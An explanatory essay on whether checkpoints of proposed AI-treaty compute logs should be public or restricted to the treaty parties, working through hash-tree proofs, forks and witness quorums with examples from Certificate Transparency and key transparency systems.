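# Public or Parties-Only Access to AI Treaty Log Checkpoints

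## What a checkpoint shows, and who might be allowed to see it

An AI treaty log is a proposed record of what AI chips have been doing. Data centres would keep it so that other countries could check whether a government obeys an international agreement. A checkpoint is a short signed statement that sums up the whole log at one moment. Whoever drafts such a treaty will have to decide whether anyone may read the checkpoints, or only the states that signed the treaty. No treaty yet restricts automated AI research (the use of AI systems to design, train and test further AI systems), and no data centre keeps a log for one.

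In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but no account of its outcome seems to have appeared by 4 December. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the two presidents also agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions, but that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

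### Why a treaty would need logs

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre without learning what they compute. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so a state that promises not to train has to offer evidence beyond its word. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart lists several kinds of evidence. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.) Data centres could log their chip activity for later audit. Verifiers could re-run a fraction of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, or classify workloads from outside by their power draw and network traffic.

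Outside measurement works best on large training runs, because their chips have to exchange data at high bandwidth. Automated research would probably be harder to distinguish, since the power use of a few thousand AI agents writing code and running small experiments may look much like that of a few thousand agents doing office work. If so, a treaty on automated research would depend more on logs than a treaty on large training runs would.

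The records are sensitive, and MIRI wants verification methods that don't expose code, model weights or training data. A log can partly meet this requirement by holding hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same string. The data centre keeps the full record of each job and puts only its hash in the log. An inspector who is later shown the record can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the log.

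Once an operator has logged something and shown a checkpoint to somebody, the operator cannot change it undetected. But the cryptography doesn't force the operator to log the truth, or to log everything. *Transparency Logs*, transparency.dev's guide to checking such logs, points out that lies can go into a log too. A job that the operator never recorded leaves no trace in the hashes, so detecting it would depend on chip counts, re-runs and whistleblowers.

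### A tree of eight entries

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes this work. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for website certificates, uses one. The leaves of the tree are the hashes of the individual entries. Hashing each pair of neighbouring leaves together gives a new hash, and the new hashes are paired and hashed in the same way until only one, the root, remains.

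Real hashes are too long to compute by hand, so here is a toy rule: multiply the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, add them, and keep the last two digits. Anyone could cheat against so weak a rule, but the tree has the same shape as a real one. Take eight entries, A to H, with the leaf hashes in the fourth row:

```
                       51                         root
           99                      22
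     65          72          61          77
  12    47    85    31    66    09    53    74    leaf hashes
   A     B     C     D     E     F     G     H    entries
```

For A and B, 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, and keeping the last two digits gives 65. For the root, 3 × 99 + 7 × 22 = 451, which gives 51. Changing any single leaf changes every number above it, including the root.

The checkpoint contains only the name of the log, the size 8, the root 51, and the operator's signature. The format's specification, *tlog checkpoint*, allows extra lines but advises against them because people who monitor the log cannot audit what those lines contain. A real checkpoint is hardly longer than the toy one. The sample in a companion specification, *tlog cosignature*, covers 20,852,163 entries in a few lines.

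Now suppose an inspector holds record F and wants to know whether the log contains it. She hashes the record and gets 09. The operator gives her an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: 66 (entry E), 77 (G and H together) and 99 (A to D together). She works upwards:

- 3 × 66 + 7 × 09 = 261, which leaves 61.
- 3 × 61 + 7 × 77 = 722, which leaves 22.
- 3 × 99 + 7 × 22 = 451, which leaves 51.

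That matches the signed root, so she has confirmed that F is in the log without seeing any of the other seven records. The proof grows very slowly with the log, from three hashes for eight entries to at most 25 for the 20.9 million in the sample.

A consistency proof lets a reader check that the operator hasn't rewritten old entries. Say a reader kept the checkpoint from when the log had only A to D, with size 4 and root 99. The operator now publishes a checkpoint with size 8 and root 51, and supplies a single hash, 22. The reader computes 3 × 99 + 7 × 22, gets 51, the new root, and knows that the new log contains the old one unchanged. One hash is enough here because the old root is itself a node in the new tree. Going from six entries (root 24) to eight takes three hashes, 99, 61 and 77. The reader rebuilds 24 from 99 and 61, then 51 from all three.

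### Two signed versions of the same log

Both proofs have a gap, and the dispute over publication is largely about that gap. Suppose entry F records a research run that the treaty forbids. The operator prepares a second version of the log in which F is a harmless job with the leaf hash 28. The numbers above it become 94, then 21, then a root of 44. The operator signs both versions and shows a different one to each of two readers:

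| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | size 8, root 51 | size 8, root 44 |
| Sixth entry | 09 (forbidden run) | 28 (harmless job) |
| Consistency proof from size 4, root 99 | 22, passes | 21, passes |
| Inclusion proof for the sixth entry | 66, 77, 99, passes | 66, 77, 99, passes |

This is a fork, or split view. Every check that either reader runs alone will succeed, so they can discover the deception only by comparing checkpoints. *tlog checkpoint* forbids an operator to sign two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect, so the two signed checkpoints prove the violation without either reader opening a record.

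Readers can compare two checkpoints by eye only when both have the same size. If one reader's checkpoint has size 8 and the other's has size 9, someone must obtain a consistency proof between them, so a right to see checkpoints is much less useful without a right to consistency proofs.

A witness automates part of the comparison. It is an independent party that remembers the latest checkpoint it has accepted, requires a consistency proof from that checkpoint to each new one, and signs the new one if the proof holds. Under *tlog cosignature*, the signature means only that, at a stated time, the largest consistent version the witness had seen had this root. It does not certify anything in the entries. A witness that has signed size 8, root 51 will refuse to sign size 8, root 44, so readers who require the same honest witness's signature cannot end up accepting conflicting versions of the log.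 If each reader relies on a different witness, the operator can still get them to accept conflicting versions.

Monitors follow a log over time. Certificate Transparency lets anyone run a monitor, which periodically contacts the logs, checks that entries have only been added, and looks for suspicious certificates. Looking for suspicious certificates requires access to every entry in readable form because, as transparency.dev explains, an ordinary log cannot prove that a search has returned every match. A monitor that sees only checkpoints and consistency proofs can detect a fork or a log that has stopped growing, but not a forbidden training run.

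### What leaks to someone who cannot read the entries

Each of these objects gives something away even when the records stay secret.

- From a checkpoint an outsider learns whose log it is, who signed, and the exact number of entries. In the *tlog* format the time comes with the witness's signature; without one, an outsider can note when the checkpoint appeared.
- From an inclusion proof an outsider learns the position of the entry and the rough size of the log, even without the checkpoint. Three hashes for the very first entry mean a log of five to eight entries; 25 hashes mean somewhere between 16.8 and 33.6 million.
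- An inclusion proof usually contains a neighbour's leaf hash as well (66, for entry E, in the example). If records follow a predictable form, an outsider can guess E's contents, hash the guess and see whether it matches. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing defeats this.
- From a series of checkpoints an outsider learns a rate. Size 4 at noon on Monday and size 8 at noon on Tuesday mean four new entries in a day.

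How much research four entries stand for depends on what the treaty counts as an entry.

### Five arrangements

A treaty therefore has more options than making the whole log public or keeping it all secret. It could open the checkpoints and close everything else, and it could also open them late or only to a short list of people. The table lists five arrangements that cover most of the possibilities. In it, "parties" means the states that have joined and any agency acting for them. Anyone who gets the checkpoints also gets the consistency proofs, for the reason given above.

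| Arrangement | Checkpoints and consistency proofs | Inclusion proofs | Entries and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything public | Anyone, at once | Anyone | Anyone |
| Public checkpoints, private entries | Anyone, at once | Parties | Parties |
| Delay or totals | Parties at once; anyone after a delay, or only as totals | Parties | Parties |
| Outside witnesses under confidentiality | Parties and named witnesses | Parties | Parties |
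| Parties only | Parties | Parties | Parties |

The last column lists the most access that might be allowed. A state might allow less, for example by letting foreign inspectors read a few selected records on site but not take copies out of the building.

Delay and totals share a row because both blur the timing. But a checkpoint published six months late still includes its root hash, so outsiders can still expose a fork, with the same delay. A bare total for an epoch (a fixed period, such as a day or a month) includes no hash, so outsiders have nothing to compare. Publishing the epoch's last root hash with the total would fix this.

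Inclusion proofs deserve their own column because they matter to people like whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer leaks the record of a forbidden run to a journalist. If the journalist may demand an inclusion proof, she can find out whether the operator ever logged the run. A refusal would also be informative, at least where the operator has already signed a promise to log that entry. In that case, IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the web standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, counts a log's failure to supply the proof as evidence that the log is not working correctly. Under the other four arrangements, she has to ask a government to check for her. But a public service that answers such requests will also answer a foreign intelligence agency testing guesses about what was logged.

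### The two claims behind the choice

The case for publishing checkpoints rests on the claim that outside readers would catch forks that the parties would miss or keep quiet about. An operator has reason to risk a fork only when it has two audiences to satisfy, such as an ally who knows that run F took place and a rival who does not. The rival can catch the fork only by getting the ally's copy, and in a treaty with two or three members there may be no one willing to share it. Publication would give the rival a copy to compare with its own. A government that does find a fork may keep quiet so that it can bargain in private or protect whoever passed it the second checkpoint. Still, the parties have intelligence services and every reason to look for forks themselves, and publishing checkpoints helps only if someone compares them.

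The argument against publication is that log size and timing expose research tempo, meaning how much AI research a site or country is doing and when that changes. Under all five arrangements, the rival government inside the treaty already has the checkpoints, so publication would only add outside readers, such as states that never joined, competing companies and investors. How much they could learn depends on how closely the entry count follows the research. If the log gains one entry per experiment, they could see a sprint before a model release or a sudden stop after an accident. They would learn almost nothing if it gains the same number of entries every hour, whatever the chips are doing.

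## Certificate Transparency: web certificate logs open to everyone

Certificate Transparency uses the most open of the five arrangements, in which anyone can download the checkpoints, the proofs and every entry in readable form. Google engineers designed it after a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority. A certificate authority checks who controls a website and signs a certificate that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site. Browsers trust many authorities. *CTng*, a paper by Kong, James and colleagues for the 2026 NDSS security conference, points out that each of the main ones can issue a certificate for any site, so an intruder needs only one weak authority to impersonate a bank or an email service.

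In July 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one valid for Google's addresses. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that month and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and did not tell the public. Somebody then used that certificate to intercept the connections of Gmail users, nearly all of them in Iran. The interception came to light in late August, when an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome. The browser had a built-in list of the authorities that Google used. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

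Until then Google had no way to look up which certificates had been issued in its name. Certificate Transparency provides one by recording certificates in public logs. Authorities can still issue false certificates, but site owners have a chance to see them. The IETF published the first version of the standard in 2013. *Aggregation-Based Gossip for Certificate Transparency* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) reports that from May 2018 Chrome would trust a new certificate only if it was publicly logged.

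### How a certificate gets into the logs

The authority first prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate plus a marker that stops browsers from accepting it. It sends the precertificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time. In 2018, that limit was 24 hours for every log Chrome trusted, according to *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* by Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring service Cert Spotter. The authority puts the promises inside the final certificate, and the browser checks them whenever someone visits the site.

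Monitors then download the new entries and search them for suspicious names. *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, by Sun, Lin and colleagues, reports that almost all logs add entries within a few minutes, so most of the delay in catching a false certificate comes from the monitors.

Ristić (2025) writes in *Waiting for Static CT Logs* that many logs hold more than two billion certificates and that five organisations (Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo) run the logs that hold most of the world's certificates. Operators keep the size down by dividing a log into shards by certificate expiry date, so a shard with "2026h2" in its name holds certificates that expire in the second half of 2026. Static CT, a newer design, is cheaper to run, and its first log costs about $10,000 a year.

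### Faults that outsiders found

In January 2017, Ayer, an outsider with no official role, searched the public logs and found certificates that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, should not have issued. His slides for a talk called Certificate Transparency list them as "test.com, example.com, O=Test". Some were about six months old when he found them. His discovery led to a Google investigation that grew from just over a hundred certificates to at least 30,000. Chrome withdrew its trust from Symantec's certificates in stages, finishing in October 2018.

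Logs also go wrong. On 30 June 2021 Ayer's monitor downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022 and computed a root hash that did not match the one in the log's signed checkpoint. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) he describes reporting the mismatch the next morning and tracing it to entry 65,562,066. The operator said that the entry's hash had "shifted one bit" before signing. Ayer checked this by flipping the bits of the correct hash one at a time until he got a hash that was in the tree. Chrome's team had also noticed problems.

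Nobody could repair the log, because a new root for the same size would have contradicted the signed one, and finding a certificate to fit the faulty hash is computationally infeasible. The operator made the log read-only, and browser makers prepared to drop it. No website had to replace a certificate, because Chrome and Apple required promises from several logs but needed only one of those logs to still be approved when someone visited the site.

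A reader who had only checkpoints and consistency proofs would have missed this fault, because the tree was internally consistent even with the faulty hash, and every new checkpoint correctly extended the old one. To detect the error, someone had to hash the certificates or at least request an inclusion proof for the affected one.

The same is true of the Halloumi2026h2 shard, which closed in 2025. In *Introducing TesseraCT static logs*, Pim van Pelt (2025) announced the Halloumi log for IPng Networks, a small Swiss operator. It had started on 24 August and ran on TesseraCT, new software from a team at Google. Fifteen days later he closed the shard. In *Retire halloumi2026h2*, van Pelt (2025) wrote that a TesseraCT bug had put incorrect data in the shard's tree at entries 4,357,956 and 4,552,365. The bug affected precertificates signed with an intermediate certificate that some authorities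 keep for that purpose.

Ayer found the bug. In the release notes for the corrected version, transparency-dev, the project behind TesseraCT, thanked "AGWA", the name of Ayer's website, for flagging it and told operators to retire any log that had stored such a precertificate. The project did not credit him with finding the two entries, so we can only infer that he first saw the fault in Halloumi itself. The inference is plausible because van Pelt had asked an "Andrew" in his launch notice to look over the test log that ran beside Halloumi. Browsers did not need to act because, according to IPng's Certificate Transparency page, its logs joined the Chrome and Apple lists in October 2025, after the shard had closed.

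Cloudflare had a similar failure that summer, and *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025) gives a full timeline. On 30 July, a shard of Cloudflare's new Raio log failed to store some of its files. Cloudflare's own monitor recorded the error within 47 minutes but sent no alert. Google passed on a report about 27 hours after the fault, and 34 minutes later Cloudflare withdrew its request for browsers to accept the log. Valenta first thanked the Chrome team for the discovery, but a member of that team replied that Ayer deserved the credit.

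In August Ayer found another fault in Raio, whose entries were missing part of the chain of certificates linking them to a trusted authority. This time Cloudflare could repair the entries, because the tree's hashes do not cover that field. Chrome's representative approved a repair that would leave the log "indistinguishable from a log that never had an issue". Cloudflare announced the repair, but an operator could rewrite such a field without announcing it. A treaty log's hashes would therefore need to cover everything that inspectors rely on.

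One person, Ayer, reported problems repeatedly in 2025. In May Ayer (2025), in *Wyvern 2026h1 contains certificates beyond expiry range*, told DigiCert that one of its logs had accepted over 3,000 certificates with the wrong expiry dates since the previous day. GoDaddy's *Precertificates incorrectly logged to DigiCert SCT Logs* describes the probable cause, a time-zone error. GoDaddy corrected the error four days after Ayer's message and then told customers to replace certificates. In December Ayer (2025) named ten authorities whose new certificates relied on promises from logs that Apple's software did not recognise.

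The record supports publication, but it depends heavily on a specialist who runs a monitoring business and a browser team willing to act on his findings. A treaty log might attract a similar specialist from academia or an arms control group. But someone with access only to checkpoints could not have made most of these discoveries.

All of these failures also look like accidents. In a talk abstract about nine years of monitoring, Ayer writes that verifiability is meant to catch malicious logs, but that "innocent operational mistakes" have caused logs to fail in practice. The cases are therefore good evidence that outsiders find errors, but much weaker evidence that they would find a government's deliberate fork.

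### Why publication has not closed the fork problem

A log open to the public can still fork. Dahlberg and colleagues describe an attack on the web in which the victim sees a version of the log that includes a false certificate, while the monitor sees a version that omits it.

Gossip protocols would expose such a fork by having readers pass on the checkpoints they receive and demand consistency proofs between them.

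Checking logs from the browser can compromise users' privacy. A browser that asks a log for proof that a certificate is included reveals which site its user has visited. Passing on a checkpoint can also identify someone, if the log gave that checkpoint to very few people. Dahlberg and colleagues proposed that network equipment, rather than browsers, collect checkpoints from passing traffic. A separate machine would then query the log through an anonymity network, so that the log's operator could not tell whom to deceive. Their simulation, based on 20 days of internet-wide measurements, suggested that a few well-connected networks could protect many users. But the method works only if checkpoints travel unencrypted, and it cannot help a user whom an attacker has cut off from the rest of the network.

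As far as they knew, nobody used gossip widely at that time. Kong and colleagues report in 2026 that the proposed protocols have still not been standardised or deployed, and that Certificate Transparency has no way to verify that a log gives everyone the same version.

Browser practice mostly supports them, though it offers some protection. Browsers require promises from more than one log, typically two, so an attacker would have to corrupt or deceive both. But the authority chooses which approved logs to use, and a dishonest authority can choose two dishonest logs. Chrome also checks a small share of the promises its users receive. Each query could refer to any of a group of certificates, which hides the user's browsing. If a sampled certificate is missing from the version of the log that Google has seen, the check should reveal a fork as well as an omission. But only one company makes this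 comparison, and a small sample could easily miss a certificate used against a handful of people.

A dishonest log hardly needs to fork to fool a browser. The browser accepts the log's signed promise to add an entry without seeing a checkpoint, so the log can sign the promise and never add the entry. A treaty could avoid this weakness by requiring inspectors to demand inclusion proofs. Inspectors could do this more easily than browsers because there would be far fewer of them and they would have no browsing history to hide.

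Kong and colleagues propose a repair in which the monitors also compare what the logs have sent them and jointly sign the version they agree on, and browsers rely on that signature. The prototype works with 32 monitors, up to eight of which may be dishonest. In general, the design needs at least 2*f* + 1 monitors to withstand *f* dishonest ones, so it needs three to withstand one. Two rival governments with one monitor each would have to add a third that both could accept.

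Witness signatures are another way to make sure all readers see the same version of a log. TesseraCT logs can now publish checkpoints that witnesses have signed. IPng runs witnesses for testing, but its production witness is still under construction, according to its page.

### How reliable the watchers are

Most site owners cannot follow the logs themselves. Sun and colleagues cite counts of about 6 million new records a day in 2018 and 15 million in 2022. Owners therefore rely on third-party monitors, which let them search by site name or send them alerts. Logging a false certificate doesn't help an owner whose monitor misses it.

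Sun and colleagues tested six such services for 52 days from January to March 2020. They chose 4,000 site names at random from lists of popular sites, dropped four that had too many certificates to search in a day, and searched for the rest on every service daily. Because no authoritative list of the correct results exists, they pooled the results from all six services and removed certificates that at most two services had returned, with exceptions for very new or short-lived ones. They then compared each service's results with the remaining 964,050 certificates.

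| Service | Missing from at least one search | Never returned | Time until nearly all late certificates appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% | 6 days |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% | 2 days |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% | 15 days |
| SSLMate (Ayer's company) | 32.2% | 0% | 2 days |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% | 34 days |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% | 3–4 days |

The first column is a strict measure, because it counts a certificate as missing even if a service was only a few days late with it. Most of SSLMate's figure comes from two searches that failed with an error message, so the user at least knew about the failure. The second column is more worrying, because Entrust and Facebook left out certificates without warning the user. Entrust returned no more than 5,000 certificates per search, and Facebook lost some whenever its results ran to more than one page. The true rates may be higher,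 since the pool excludes any certificate that every service missed.

Some of the faults would have helped an attacker. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBoOK.cOm" would not have appeared in a search for "www.facebook.com", although browsers treat the two as the same address. In all, the study identified 14 possible design or programming faults. The researchers reported bugs to the companies, and Facebook corrected its paging error but then capped its results at 10,000.

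These figures are six years old. Google has since suspended its service and the others may have improved, but the problem remains. In June 2026 a participant in *Freezing log lists and adding mimic logs Requirements* (2026), a discussion on the mailing list used by browser teams and log operators, apologised for the poor service at crt.sh, the best performer in the table.

Even an expert owner can miss certificates issued for its own address. Ristić reports that Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve unauthorised certificates between February 2024 and August 2025 for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, which browsers use to turn site names into network addresses. Cloudflare runs logs and sells monitoring, yet it learned of the certificates only when an outsider raised them on a public mailing list in September 2025. Chrome, Firefox and Safari had never trusted Fina,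 but Microsoft had, and it moved to block the certificates. A June 2026 post on the *Sigsum mailing lists*, which serve a project that builds simpler logs, cites the case as a sign that it is hard to keep a monitor working.

The evidence was therefore open to anyone for eighteen months. Publication made the discovery possible, but it did not make anyone responsible for looking. A treaty that relies on public readers would be safer if it also paid or required someone to read what is published.

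### Host names on public record

Site owners lose some privacy because the logs are open. A certificate lists the host names it covers, and the log publishes them within minutes. A name may reveal a staff login page, a half-finished test server or an unannounced product. Certificates expire and need replacing, so a long series of entries also shows roughly when a service started and whether it still runs.

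Scanners pick up these names quickly. To measure this, researchers obtained certificates for random, unguessable host names that appeared nowhere else, then recorded who looked them up. The first look-ups came within minutes of logging, and some of the visitors then probed the machines. Automated systems would probably start reading anything a treaty log published in real time just as quickly.

The log exists so that owners can spot certificates they never ordered, and redacting names to protect sensitive information would hide the part owners need to see. The public entry would replace the sensitive part of a name with a question mark, as in "?.delta.com", while the certificate itself kept the full name. If an attacker obtained a false certificate for delta.com's login page, the airline would find an entry for "?.delta.com" among its many genuine ones and couldn't tell from the name whether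 the certificate was false.

Monitors also missed some redacted certificates. Sun and colleagues examined 42,269 redacted certificates from 1,898 sites. The Facebook and Google services could find a certificate if at least one name in it was unredacted, but not if every name was redacted.

Chrome never accepted redacted entries, and the IETF left redaction out of version 2.0 of the standard. That version offers two other ways to keep names private. An owner can get a wildcard certificate, which covers every host under a domain without listing them. Or the owner can use an intermediate authority that can issue certificates only for the owner's own domains, in which case the log needs to record only the intermediate authority's certificate. Both methods make the log a less detailed record of what exists.

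The objection to redaction is weaker for a treaty log. Millions of site owners need to check web certificates, and no private channel could serve them all, so whatever they need to see has to be public. A treaty has a short list of inspectors, who could see the full records in private.

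## Key directories and software logs: public checkpoints over private entries

Certificate logs are open because site owners need to read them. Other systems let outsiders check a log's consistency while seeing little or none of its contents. Google's Go Checksum Database, which protects software written in the Go language, does this only in part, since its entries are public but the code itself is not in the log. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* explains that the database records the name, version and hash of each package of code that Google's download service has seen. A programmer's computer rejects a package unless an inclusion proof ties its hash to a checkpoint.

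That check gives little protection if Google can show one log to a targeted programmer and another to everyone else. Witnesses are supposed to prevent this, and can do so without reading any entries.

### How a witness decides whether to sign

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* is part of C2SP, the family of open specifications that includes the checkpoint format described earlier. To see how it works with the tree of eight entries, suppose a witness last signed the checkpoint with size 4 and root 99, and the log has since grown to size 8, with root 51.

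1. The log sends the witness the old size (4), the consistency proof (22) and the new signed checkpoint.
2. The witness looks up the log's name in its list and checks the signature with the key it holds for that log. It refuses unknown logs and bad signatures.
3. It checks that 4 is the size it last signed. If not, it refuses and replies with the size it has on record, so that an honest log can send the right proof.
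4. It checks that the proof leads from root 99 to root 51. If the proof fails, it refuses, and it may keep the request as possible evidence against the log.
5. It records size 8, root 51 as its latest checkpoint, then returns its signature with the time.

The witness must update its record before replying and handle requests one at a time. Otherwise it could sign a checkpoint of size 9, overwrite its record with size 8 from a slower request, and later accept a different checkpoint of size 9.

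The witness now rejects the forked version, with size 8 and root 44, whichever old size the log submits. An old size of 4 doesn't match the 8 that the witness has already recorded, and if the log submits 8, the sizes match but the roots differ.

The witness learns the log's name, the old and new sizes, the root, up to 63 hashes from inside the tree, and the time of the request, but it never receives a record. In the specification's example, the log grows from 20,852,014 entries to 20,852,163 with a proof of four hashes, so the witness knows that 149 entries have arrived since it last signed. If a log grows by one entry at a time, the proof can include the new entry's leaf hash. When the toy tree grows from size 4 to size 5, the whole proof is 66, the hash of entry E. A witness could guess what the record contains and check each guess against that hash, unless the operator had added a secret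 random number to the record.

Strangers can learn the size too. The protocol requires each request to include a checkpoint with the log's valid signature, but it does not identify the sender. Anyone who obtained one old checkpoint could therefore submit it with an old size of zero. The witness would reject the request, but its reply would contain the size of the latest checkpoint it had signed. Revealing the size is harmless for a public log, but treaty parties that wanted witnesses to keep checkpoints confidential would have to change the reply or restrict who could contact the witnesses.

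### How many signatures are enough

Readers who don't want to depend on a single witness can require a quorum, meaning a minimum number of signatures from an agreed list of witnesses. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) works out how large the quorum has to be.

Suppose there are *N* witnesses, of which up to *F* may be dishonest, and each reader requires *Q* signatures on a checkpoint. Two conflicting checkpoints need 2*Q* signatures in total, so at least 2*Q* − *N* witnesses must sign both. An honest witness never signs both, so no such fork can get through if 2*Q* − *N* is larger than *F*. With *N* = 3*F* + 1, the smallest sufficient quorum is 2*F* + 1, or three signatures out of four if one witness may be dishonest.

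The same arithmetic gives the other rows below.

| Witnesses | Signatures required | Fewest witnesses that must sign both sides of a fork | Dishonest witnesses it can withstand | Refusals that stop the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The last column matters because a dishonest witness can also do harm by staying silent. With four witnesses and three required signatures, if one witness stays silent, the other three must always be online. Ten witnesses with a quorum of six can tolerate one dishonest witness even if the rest are online only about 70% of the time. In a treaty, a government might withhold its signature during an unrelated dispute, and the log would stall as it would in a power cut.

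The proof that this prevents forks also requires that all readers use the same set of witnesses and that at least one reader be an honest mirror, which keeps its own copy of the entries. Then no reader can end up with a version different from the mirror's or any other reader's. The entries in a treaty log would be hashes, so a mirror could copy them without holding the records. But publishing checkpoints alone would not meet the mirror condition, because somebody would still have to receive all the hashes.

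Valsorda's own service, a directory of public keys for a file encryption program, shows how easily a quorum can be too small. It accepts a checkpoint signed by two of three witnesses, which are run by Google's TrustFabric team, the Swedish company Mullvad and his own organisation, Geomys. He writes that clients are safe from a split view unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log. The table gives a lower threshold, because with two of three a single dishonest witness is enough. Geomys, for example, could sign one version of the log alongside TrustFabric and another alongside Mullvad. Since Geomys also operates the directory, it could in principle fork the log without any help. This hardly matters in a demonstration, but a treaty with the same quorum would have the same weakness if the state that runs the log supplied one of the three witnesses.

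Readers can also set different quorums, provided the quorums overlap. Valsorda gives the example of clients that accept any three signatures out of ten. Monitors then need at least eight to guarantee that the two sets share a witness. If they share only one, a fork fails only if that witness is honest. In April 2026 the witness protocol still had no agreed way to get the extra signatures to monitors.

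### The public witness network in late 2026

Witnesses take few resources to run, and the mathematics behind them has been available for years. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) reports collecting signatures from more than 8,000 simulated witnesses in about two seconds. The live network is far smaller, and most of it is still being tested.

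In April 2026 Google listed one witness for development and one for staging, the last step before regular service, and was still preparing a production witness. In late November IPng's Certificate Transparency page gave no launch date for its production witness either. IPng has load-tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and promises best-effort support for it until December 2029. Geomys' staging witness, described in *The Navigli Staging Witness*, runs development software, and its operators tell users to expect bugs.

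Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* describes a production policy with two logs and three witnesses. Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis run the witnesses, and two of these companies also run the logs.

Counting witnesses can overstate how independent they are. Transparency.dev's undated post *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted custodians hold 15 small dedicated devices called ArmoredWitnesses. It also acknowledges that TrustFabric's reputation backs all of them, so a cautious reader would probably count the 15 as one witness in the table above.

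Software logs have also been slow to adopt the network. Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, planned to add witness signatures to version 2 of its log, Rekor. But according to Sigstore's *rekor evolution*, the public service will keep version 1 as its default for the foreseeable future because version 2 would break existing software. Most users will probably have to wait longer for the signatures.

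A treaty body could run the existing witness software. It would have more trouble finding operators who are independent of the log and of one another, and who will respond to failures at night.

### Directories of messaging keys

To send someone an encrypted message, an app looks up that person's public key in a directory run by the messaging company. A dishonest or hacked directory could supply a false key, and whoever held the matching private key could read the message and pass it on. Key transparency makes the directory commit to its answers, so a false key leaves evidence.

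This approach began with CONIKS, a 2015 design mostly by researchers at Princeton. A company using it puts its users' keys in a hash tree and signs a new root at regular intervals. Each user's app looks up that user's name and raises an alarm if it finds a key the user never created. Nobody needs to read the whole directory, and the company doesn't have to publish a list of its users.

Directories hide email addresses with a verifiable random function, or VRF, because addresses are easy to guess and anyone could check a guess against an ordinary hash. A VRF works like a hash that only the holder of a private key can compute, and the holder can prove that a result is correct. Valsorda's directory stores the VRF value of each email address next to a hash of the user's public key. A stranger can download every entry without learning an address. The server has to compute the value for any guess,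 so it can limit how many guesses a stranger tests. Because the same address always produces the same value, the stranger can still see how often an unnamed user has changed keys.

Valsorda writes that Apple, WhatsApp and Signal have deployed key transparency. Their directories are more complicated than his but offer better privacy and scalability in some settings.

Some of that complication comes from the order of the entries. Meiklejohn and colleagues explain that a log adds new entries at its right-hand edge, which keeps consistency proofs short. A directory sorts its entries by name to make look-ups fast, so new keys are inserted throughout the tree. Proving that an update has not changed the old entries takes much more work, which most designs give to an auditor.

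Cloudflare has been WhatsApp's outside auditor since 2024. For each epoch, it receives the old root, the new root and a proof containing hashes of the affected parts of the tree. It checks that the update only adds entries, then signs the new root. It never sees phone numbers or messages. WhatsApp also publishes the proofs, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the audit.

Without that option, users have to trust that the auditor has done its work. Meiklejohn and colleagues object that nobody can verify whether such auditors do their checks. They propose a directory called Mog, in which each user can audit the full history of their own key with a reasonable amount of work. The IETF is working on the same problem. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), which was still a draft in July, sets out a design. According to Transparency.dev's *And that’s a wrap!* (2025),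 McMillion argued at a conference in October 2025 that the protocol helps remove the need for an independent third party. Rival governments would have good reason to want a system that doesn't need one, since they may never agree on a third party.

### What a privacy proof allows to leak

CONIKS hid names but did not define exactly what an observer could learn from a series of roots and proofs. SEEMless, a 2019 design by Melissa Chase and colleagues, formally defines this, and WhatsApp's directory builds on it.

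The designers first write down a leakage function, which takes the directory's true history and returns only the facts that they accept an observer will learn. They then imagine a simulator, a program that receives only this output and must produce its own roots and proofs. If no feasible attacker can tell these from the real ones, the real ones reveal nothing beyond the leakage, because any further information they revealed would let the attacker identify the fakes.

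SEEMless leaks the number of updates in each epoch, which shows roughly how busy the epoch was. The auditor needs to see how the tree has changed, and that reveals the count. SEEMless does close the gap in Valsorda's simpler directory. It gives each new version of a user's key a fresh label, so an outside observer can't link the versions without the server's help.

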